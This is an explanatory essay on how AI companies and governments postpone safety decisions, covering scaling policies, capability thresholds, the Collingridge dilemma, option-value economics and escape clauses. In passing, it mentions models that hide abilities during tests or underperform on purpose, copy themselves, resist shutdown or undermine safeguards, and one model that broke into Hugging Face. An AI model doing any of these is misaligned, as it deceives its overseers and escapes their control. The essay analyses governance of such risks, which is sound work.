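# Postponing Hard AI Safety Decisions Until Capabilities Arrive, and Whether It Works

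## What it means to postpone a safety decision

AI companies and governments often postpone a hard safety decision until the capability that would force it exists. In a clear example from September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with rules for handling future models more dangerous than the ones it had (Anthropic, 2023). The policy centers on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models grow more capable. Anthropic loosely based these levels on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens.

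ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic described both levels in detail. For ASL-3 it promised, among other things, security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model. For ASL-4 the summary table contained only a promise to define the capabilities and warning signs before training any ASL-3 model, and for ASL-5 and above it contained only an ellipsis.

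Anthropic explained why it had postponed defining ASL-4. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model, and definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The policy included a guess at what ASL-4 might involve, with a warning that the final version would probably look quite different. When it announced the policy, Anthropic added that the safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had "intentionally left" the later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood more. They were still largely undefined when it restructured the policy that month.

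A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so the term applies to different models over time. In 2023 it applied to Claude 2 and its rivals, which were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026, as Anthropic noted, language models could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Anyone who writes rules for frontier models is therefore partly writing them for systems they have never seen.

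A scaling policy, also known as a frontier safety framework, is a company's published set of rules tying more capable models to stronger safeguards. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version of the company's policy, summarizes its core as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with broadly similar frameworks. These policies began as voluntary documents, and each company can revise its own. Anthropic has done so repeatedly, most recently with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

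A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are numerical. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test for autonomy with tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it would cross the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The threshold for misuse had no such figure and depended on whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic conceded that experts disagreed about how to measure nearly every part of that.

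### The parts of a deferral

A deferral leaves a decision open, with a stated or implied promise to make it later. The revisit is the moment when the decision falls due, and the trigger is the event, date or test result that should prompt the revisit. While the decision is open, the activity either continues or stays off limits, and whichever applies is the default.

Anthropic postponed deciding how to recognize an ASL-4 model and what safeguards to put around it. Tests for ASL-3 capabilities would trigger that decision. The company promised to run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly computing power adjusted upward for better training methods. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level that worried it. Training could continue until the tests showed that a model was near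 ASL-3. It then had to stop until the ASL-3 security measures were in place and Anthropic had written its definition of ASL-4.

That switch in the default is probably the most important part of the design. It means that people who want to continue the activity have to get a decision first, when otherwise they could get their way by doing nothing. Anthropic's deferral was therefore fairly demanding on paper. How demanding it was in practice depended on whether the company left the rule alone until the trigger was met, and whether it noticed when that happened.

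A refusal differs from a postponement because it closes the question. When the US Department of War pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, the company's chief executive refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, calling it "incompatible with democratic values" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). A more accurate model doesn't answer that objection, and if anything it makes the surveillance more effective.

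Delegation gives a decision to someone else, who might make it the same day, while deferral moves it to a later time. The two can overlap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes delegation as a strategy that takes little thought beforehand and leaves the hard thinking to whoever eventually decides, who can be one's own future self. Many constitutions combine delegation and deferral. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, examined 981 national constitutions and found that 579 (59%) explicitly left at least one issue to ordinary law, for a later legislature to settle. Drafters do this to reach agreement when time is short and to avoid entrenching a mistake before they know enough, but they usually have little control over their successors. A company that postpones a decision about its own models will still make the decision itself, though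 the people deciding and the money at stake may both have changed a few years later.

Neglect is harder to tell apart from deferral, since from outside both look like inaction. Ginsburg and Dixon faced this problem with constitutions that are silent on an issue. The silence may reflect a choice to leave the issue to the future, but perhaps the drafters never thought of it, or had no view on who should settle it. Ginsburg and Dixon therefore counted only explicit clauses. A similar test works for AI, which is whether anyone wrote the question down and whether someone in particular is responsible for answering it. Anthropic's gap at ASL-4 passes easily, but governments do worse. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay on why states hesitate to regulate, describes most of them as in "wait-and-see mode", which sets no trigger and names nobody who must act. Deferral can also turn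 into neglect. Ginsburg and Dixon warn that later legislatures may never get around to the work that the drafters left them.

### Four forms

A company can postpone a safety decision by **leaving a blank to be filled in later**. ASL-4 in the 2023 policy is the standard example. The company commits to having an answer, perhaps by a certain point, but doesn't say what the answer will be. This is easy when the policy is written, but it gets harder later, when the company has a nearly finished model and must write the rule that might stop it. Google DeepMind's first framework left a partial blank. It listed dangerous capabilities and a menu of protective measures, but left it to a later version to match the measures to the capabilities.

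An **if-then commitment** is a promise to take a specified protective step if a specified capability appears, and to delay a model if the step isn't ready. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example. Suppose that, with a model's coaching, a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have a better than one in ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that could do neither should not deploy or even keep the model.

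If-then commitments are appealing partly for political reasons. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, since the doubters think it will require little of them beyond some testing. An if-then commitment also postpones much less than leaving the decision open, because the developer has already decided what to do and only has to settle a question of fact. In Sunstein's terms, this is close to a rule, since the hard thinking is done early and the later choice is almost mechanical. But someone still has to judge whether a model has the capability, and the Carnegie primer concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule this out completely.

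In the statement rejecting mass surveillance, Amodei also declined to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, but his reason was that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough", and he offered to help improve them. This implies that he would reconsider once they were reliable enough, though he gave no figure for how reliable that would be.

**A review on a fixed date** uses the calendar as the trigger. Anthropic's three-monthly tests worked this way, and since February 2026 the company has promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Lawmakers use a stronger version, the sunset clause, under which a provision lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. The advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to agree on whether anything important has happened. But the date isn't tied to the technology's progress, so a model may cross a threshold the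 week after a review. And unless the default changes on that date, as it does under a sunset clause, the reviewers can meet and change nothing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why postponement is both tempting and risky comes from British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes its best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

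The argument is that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Early in a technology's life, they can change it but don't know enough to say how, or even whether they should. By the time they know, it is too expensive to change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the automobile. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Decades later the problems were obvious, but by then much else depended on the car as it was.

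This growing difficulty of changing or stopping a technology is called entrenchment. It is partly technical, because technologies come to rely on one another and changing one means changing many. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasizes the groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continuing. Postponing a decision can bring knowledge but reduces control, so it is worthwhile only if the knowledge arrives while some control remains.

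Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it at small cost. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several related remedies, including keeping a range of technical options alive and favoring projects with low fixed costs. They also complain, with some justice, that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. Collingridge called time itself a "powerful closer of options", so postponing a decision does not keep the choice open unless someone works to keep it open and pays for that work.

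Croy finds the theory weakest on how much to pay for ease of correction, because nobody can say early on what it is worth. A car maker in 1908 could hardly have budgeted to monitor a kind of pollution that nobody had imagined. Croy also thinks the choice between ignorance and helplessness is too stark, since most technologies fall in between. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone had been able to forecast those of the first cars.

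That second objection seems right, and it applies to AI. In 2023 Anthropic could already name self-replication and help with biological weapons as dangers, before it thought any of its models seriously posed either one. It didn't know when these dangers would arrive, how to measure them reliably or, for the higher levels, how to remedy them. But it still knew more about the dangers ahead than a car maker did in 1908.

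Later experience has also made the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as pollutants from combustion. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build in layers of backup. But they often acted late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. Catching up afterward counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. The article also lists the kinds of risk that have proved hardest to manage, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models fairly well.

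Anyone considering a deferral therefore has to ask first whether the evidence will come. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that no test could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, so a capability might arrive without a clear signal. The second question is whether anyone could still act on a clear signal once customers, investors and perhaps an army rely on the technology. The third is whether the promise will still be in force by then. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, and any other change required only consultation with a trust the company had set up itself and approval from its own board.

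## When waiting is better than deciding now

Economists worked out in the 1970s when it is better to postpone an irreversible choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both start with conservation problems. Henry's example was a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners commonly handled such cases by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average and comparing the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

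*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the argument in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and learns what each use is worth in the second period when that period begins. Development is permanent, so developing in the first period settles both. Preserving the land lets the planner pick the better use later, which is worth E[max(preserve, develop)], the average value of whichever use turns out better. A planner who ignores the coming information counts only max(E[preserve], E[develop]), the larger of the two average values. This is never more than E[max(preserve, develop)], and the difference is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known.

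Suppose that in the second period developed land will certainly be worth 6, while preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. Preserved land is then worth 5 on average, which is less than developed land. But a planner who has preserved the land can keep it that way if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it for 6 otherwise, which averages 8. The option value is therefore 2, and the planner should preserve the land for now unless developing it early brings in more than 2 extra in the first period.

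This result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. When the planner can choose how much to develop, and benefits don't rise linearly with development, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favor holding back.

### From forests to factories

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the standard example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $300 on average, so under the usual rule the firm would build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should wait, because the flexibility is worth $86.

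That $86 is the net value of waiting, which Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates from the value of learning, given that one waits. A firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would make about $273. Learning the price is therefore worth about $114, and the delay costs about $27. With a slower flow of information or a costlier delay, the net value could easily be negative.

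In Pindyck's example, the firm should build the factory at once if it costs less than $642, because the year of revenue lost by waiting outweighs the chance of avoiding a mistake. Waiting is also worth less when the opportunity may vanish, such as when a rival is about to enter the market or a patent is about to expire.

According to Fisher, the option to postpone a decision has value only if the decider will learn something in the meantime and will still be free to use it.

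### Restraint can be irreversible too

Irreversibility supports caution in the forest example, but it can also favor delaying a policy. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility and that "they work in opposite directions". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and damage to ecosystems can be permanent, which favors acting early. But a coal-burning utility can't recover the money it spent on scrubbers if the pollution turns out to matter little, which favors waiting. In Pindyck's basic model, where the whole cost of a policy is sunk, greater uncertainty raises the level of harm at which a government should act.

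According to Sims, an economist who studies the timing of environmental policy, economic irreversibility often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. Sims counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as economic irreversibility. *Regulatory real options*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, applies the same reasoning to regulation generally. Governments seldom repeal rules, so a government that regulates early gives up the option to wait, much as a firm does when it builds a factory.

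Acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects, and which matter more depends partly on how fast people learn and how fast the problem develops. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when learning is slow and the climate may tip quickly.

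For AI, both kinds of irreversibility seem plausible. A company can't recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them, and it may never regain a market it gave up to a competitor. Some restrictions are also much easier to undo than others. A six-month pause that ends by itself creates fewer lasting commitments than a licensing agency with staff and political supporters.

### A worked example

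Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being dangerous (p = 0.3). If it is dangerous and nobody restricts it, the harm is H = 100. Restricting it causes a loss of C = 20 whether or not the danger is real. The expected loss is therefore 20 from restricting now and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from never restricting, so restricting is the better choice if those are the only two options.

Waiting is a third choice, and its cost depends on two more numbers. Detection, d, is the chance that the decider discovers a real danger during the wait. The remaining ability to act, r, is the chance that restriction is still possible by then. If the technology is safe, waiting costs nothing. If it is dangerous, the decider pays 20 with probability dr and suffers the full 100 otherwise. On average, waiting costs

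30 − 24dr,

where 24 is the 30% chance of danger multiplied by the 80 saved by restricting in time. Waiting beats restricting now when

dr > (pH − C) / p(H − C) = 10/24, or about 0.417.

If d and r are both 0.9, waiting has an expected loss of 10.56, roughly half that of restricting now. If both are 0.6, the expected loss is 21.36, slightly worse than restricting now. The two options break even when d and r are both about 0.65. Because d and r are multiplied, a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. A decider who is certain to detect the danger but has only a 40% chance of still being able to act should restrict now.

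Waiting with d and r at 0.6 is still much better than never restricting. Supporters of a weak deferral can therefore defend it easily by comparing it with doing nothing and leaving out the option of restricting now.

The threshold also rises with the chance of danger and the size of the harm. If the chance of danger is 60%, dr has to exceed 0.833, so 0.9 for each of d and r is no longer enough. If the chance stays at 30% but the harm is 1,000, dr has to exceed 0.952. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe that large should accept waiting only with nearly perfect detection and a nearly certain ability to act. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% and the harm at 100 should always prefer waiting to restricting now, because the loss from restriction is then greater than the average harm it prevents. People who agree about d and r can therefore still disagree about waiting.

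### Where the evidence comes from

The example treats d as fixed, but d depends on what people do during the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's harms just by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, and some industries that have adopted the technology won't be able to give it up if a disaster occurs. Under these assumptions, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

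"Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that when possible damages are large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when the long-run benefits are enormous, a short delay loses only a small share of them. Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite advice by changing one assumption. He assumes that harms come to light only through real use, so a society that holds back learns nothing. For example, a technology might bring a benefit of 1 per period and have a 60% chance of causing damage of 2 per period. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the damage is real, and society can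 drop the technology if it is. With the second period discounted by a tenth, the 40% chance that the technology is safe is worth 0.36, which is more than the expected first-period loss. If society can't reverse the adoption, the same figures make it best not to adopt at all.

The case for learning by use is strongest where mistakes are easy to undo, but it can still hold when there is some irreversibility. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the release of genetically modified organisms, where the information may come only from an irreversible commitment, and the usual case for waiting can then disappear.

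AI companies can learn both by testing a model before release and by seeing the failures that appear only after people start using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning for a firm that either cares less than society about the harms or gains more from success. It proves that the regulator's policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator. A firm that scales more slowly than the cap allows does so because it values the chance to stop later, and this never makes society worse off in the paper's model.

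Besides allowing time to gather evidence, waiting can allow time to develop protections. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) studies a regulator who promises to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay in developing it. In a scenario built on forecasters' judgments, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection. Safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all the company's computing power devoted to it. That fits within the 30 months the regulator allows for development, but if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the regulator has to write the rules without knowing it.

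### What the example leaves out

False alarms increase the average loss from waiting. If tests wrongly flag a safe technology a fifth of the time, and d and r are both 0.9, it rises from 10.56 to 13.08, which is still less than the average loss from restricting now. A decider worried about false alarms may also demand stronger evidence before acting, which lowers d.

For some technologies, the example's bigger omission is harm during the wait. It assumes that a restriction imposed in time prevents all the damage. With d and r at 0.9, about 39 of the 100 units of damage would have to occur during the wait before restricting now became the better choice. Gradual harm may stay below that level, but a single irreversible accident wouldn't.

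The example is also unfavorable to early restriction, because it treats the whole cost of 20 as sunk. Suppose the decider could save half of that cost by lifting the restriction once the technology was shown to be safe, and that safe technologies were always shown to be safe. Restricting now would then cost 13 on average, and waiting would be better only if dr were above 0.708.

The calculation's most questionable assumption is that whoever detects the danger and can still restrict will want to. If the probability of that is one half, perhaps because new leaders care more about revenue, waiting with d and r at 0.9 has an expected loss of 20.28. Waiting had looked much better than restricting immediately, but under this assumption it is slightly worse.

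### Time inconsistency

A decision-maker may abandon a plan even if their aims never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker may later not want to carry out a policy that was the best choice when they adopted it. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is for nobody to build there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build the levees, people who understand its incentives will build houses, because they expect it to change its mind once the houses are there. The government then builds the levees, and ends up with the worse outcome even though it made the best available choice at every step.

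Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise a patent to encourage someone to invent it. Once it exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasizes that the problem can arise even without selfish rulers or conflicting interests, in a society of identical households.

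An AI company that promises to stop at some future capability is in much the same position as the government with the flood plain. If customers and investors doubt the promise, they will build businesses on the assumption that the company will continue. By the time the capability arrives, stopping would hurt them, and the company may sincerely conclude that continuing is best in the circumstances. If they had believed the promise, fewer would have depended on the product and stopping would have done less harm. So r depends partly on whether people expect the decider to act.

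Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to follow rules instead of choosing afresh each time. A rule can depend on evidence, so it can keep some of the flexibility that makes waiting valuable. An if-then commitment, such as "restrict if this test shows this result", keeps the value of learning whether a danger exists and gives up only the freedom to reconsider the response. Losing that freedom matters if the response turns out to be wrong, which is a real possibility when the rule concerns systems that nobody has built.

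Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the best worst-case guarantee, their adjustable cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. They assume the regulator always wants what is best for society, so the result does not apply to one who stops wanting that.

### Early rules and moving targets

Much of the disagreement about AI regulation is about these same quantities, though the debates rarely use this vocabulary. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues for early rules largely on the grounds that d and r are too low to rely on. Most early AI policy focused on testing models before release, which CFG considers useful but too late. Dangerous abilities may appear only in complicated real settings, or after someone modifies a model that passed its tests. Removing a model's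 safeguards by further training can cost as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do.

Another drawback of testing a finished model, CFG points out, is that someone could steal it or release it by accident even if its developer decided never to deploy it. Competition between companies and countries makes these problems worse by encouraging them to cut corners. CFG therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop, to require safety guarantees before development begins, and to cooperate internationally so that developers feel less pressure to race.

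The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to regulate. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in mid-2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, uses the EU AI Act as its main example. The Act's drafters first focused on particular uses of AI, but then general-purpose models became the center of the field. The drafters added obligations based on the computing power used to train a model, but then developers began getting large gains from letting models compute for longer when answering. Leicht thinks that SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have had the same problem with its computing thresholds.

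The worked example leaves out this objection because it assumes a restriction always works. Suppose an early rule covers the systems that turn out to be dangerous with probability e, and imposing it causes a loss of 20 whether or not it covers them. The expected loss from restricting now is then 20 + 30(1 − e). If e is below two-thirds, the early rule is worse than doing nothing, and at one half the expected loss is 35. Leicht's objection is therefore strong wherever a rule depends on technical details. It is much weaker against the broadest measures, such as a ban on developing a whole class of systems, which are less likely to miss the dangerous systems but have a far higher C.

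A later rule should be better targeted, but Leicht sees a risk in simply waiting. A sudden advance could change what AI can do almost overnight, and governments might recognize what needed regulating only "once it's already too late". Leicht opposed the moratorium partly for that reason.

Leicht is also skeptical of conditional laws, which would take effect only when AI met some technical test. Companies may be unsure whether a law applies to them if its condition is vague, but developers can manipulate a precise condition, for example by having a model deliberately underperform on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. The first two problems also apply to companies' if-then commitments.

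Another option is to penalize companies after they cause harm. In a working paper, Joshua Gans finds that liability for harm does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That seems reasonable for harms a company can pay for. It is much less reassuring for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, since the threat of a larger penalty would then have little effect.

Leicht does support some measures now, including whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and outside testing. These depend less on which kind of AI comes next, do little harm if the danger turns out not to be real, and help governments notice if it is. In the example, they mainly raise d. Leicht also favors building the state's own capacity, which would do more to raise r.

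## How AI companies' safety policies leave decisions for later

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish scaling policies in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would name the thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies at that point. The Seoul commitments therefore deferred these decisions until a set date, and they left each company free to choose its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy by late 2025.

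A scaling policy needs several parts to work as a rule, including a capability threshold, a test for that threshold, a safeguard required for any model past it, a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready, and some limit on who can change the other parts. Companies have settled some of these parts and left others for later, and they differ a good deal in which ones.

### OpenAI's framework, part by part

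OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. In self-improvement, one way for a model to be Critical is to let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

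The tests leave more room for judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can also order slower work, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. Whatever the scores, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research.

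OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. For each release, OpenAI works out how the harm could happen, picks safeguards against each route, and decides how to measure them and what result is good enough. An appendix gives examples of safeguards but isn't meant as a definitive checklist. So the company that wants to release the model also decides what "sufficiently" means for it. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

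In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a safeguards standard for Critical models. Its instruction in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had one. Anthropic's policy had taken the same approach to ASL-4 two years earlier, leaving the standard unwritten but making stopping the default.

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a decision its policy had left for later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring and protection of the model's weights, and paused only the activities that didn't yet meet the new controls. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning,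 a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had paused this training partly because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

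Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it specified them on August 7, so only work that fell short of them had to halt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) fits that reading, since it describes pausing workloads until they complied. On a stricter reading, OpenAI needed a general written standard for Critical models before any further development. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

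The delay and the new controls were real, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But nobody outside the company could have said beforehand what would be enough. In a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This was a large improvement, and OpenAI had other layers of protection. However, the framework set no figure that a Critical model had to reach, so the pass mark could just as well have been 80% or 99%.

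### How other companies divide it up

Anthropic has tended to specify the result it wants and leave the method open. In October 2024, it described the protections it planned against misuse of ASL-3 models. They included filters that would check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and quick repairs whenever someone found a way around the filters. Anthropic labeled these descriptions non-binding. Leaving the method open seems sensible here, because the best method was still changing and the goal didn't depend on it.

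Since it restructured the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models, and on a public roadmap of safety goals. Some of those goals are easy to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one was to build an internal system that could find holes in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, and met the goal in October 2026. A goal like this commits the company to doing the work by a certain date, whatever its models can do by then.

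Anthropic's experience also suggests that a threshold can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. Version 3.0 of its policy set a threshold for AI research at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

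In the same April revision, Anthropic stated more clearly that it could pause development even when its policy didn't require it. This adds no obligation, since a company can do that anyway. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request an outside review of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Outside review makes the judgments easier to check, though the company still writes the rule.

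Google DeepMind committed less firmly to a pause. Under its 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, was a more precise early-warning test. The company could therefore respond to missing safeguards with more testing instead of a pause, though a better test may be the right response to an ambiguous warning. Google has since revised the framework, partly to recommend a level of security for each threshold.

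Meta's framework of February 2025 made a firmer commitment at the highest level of risk. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. It mostly left open how to judge whether a model met that description. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders can check that figure far more easily than a word like "sufficiently". But it measures how often a safeguard works on a chosen set of questions, so a much more knowledgeable model could pass with the same score while giving more dangerous answers to the questions it did answer.

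### Ways of leaving a question open

OpenAI's Critical standard is a fairly strict kind of deferral, because the level is undefined but requires a halt. OpenAI treats some other dangers more loosely, by placing them in what it calls Research Categories. In 2025 these included models that act alone over long tasks, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their own safeguards, or deliberately do badly on safety tests. OpenAI attached some interim measures. For example, it can use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if it suspects the model is underperforming on purpose. But these categories have no High or Critical thresholds, and OpenAI planned to respond to self-copying models by moving the danger onto the main list. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise set no threshold for cyber operations, but kept them under assessment.

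By default, development stops if a model reaches an undefined Critical level but continues while a category is under study. Someone who wants to postpone a decision without slowing development would therefore prefer to keep the category under study.

OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. This is sensible, because a threshold nobody can measure is of little use, but it also means that the least understood dangers get the weakest rules. Another criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes damage that builds up slowly and can still be repaired.

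Companies also postpone decisions, less visibly, by using vague words. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help, and the safeguards must "sufficiently" minimize the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. In Sunstein's terms, a company that writes "appropriate" has delegated the decision to its own future staff. They will know more about the model than the drafters did, but they will also know what the company would lose from a delay.

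Escape clauses let a company decide later to weaken safeguards it has already chosen. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it is.

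These conditions are real constraints, and the public announcement would probably embarrass OpenAI enough to discourage casual use of the clause. But the last one only requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the condition. The remaining limit is then OpenAI's judgment that overall risk won't rise by much, which is easier to make once a rival has already raised it. Even without the clause, OpenAI's advisory group considers rivals' deployments when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

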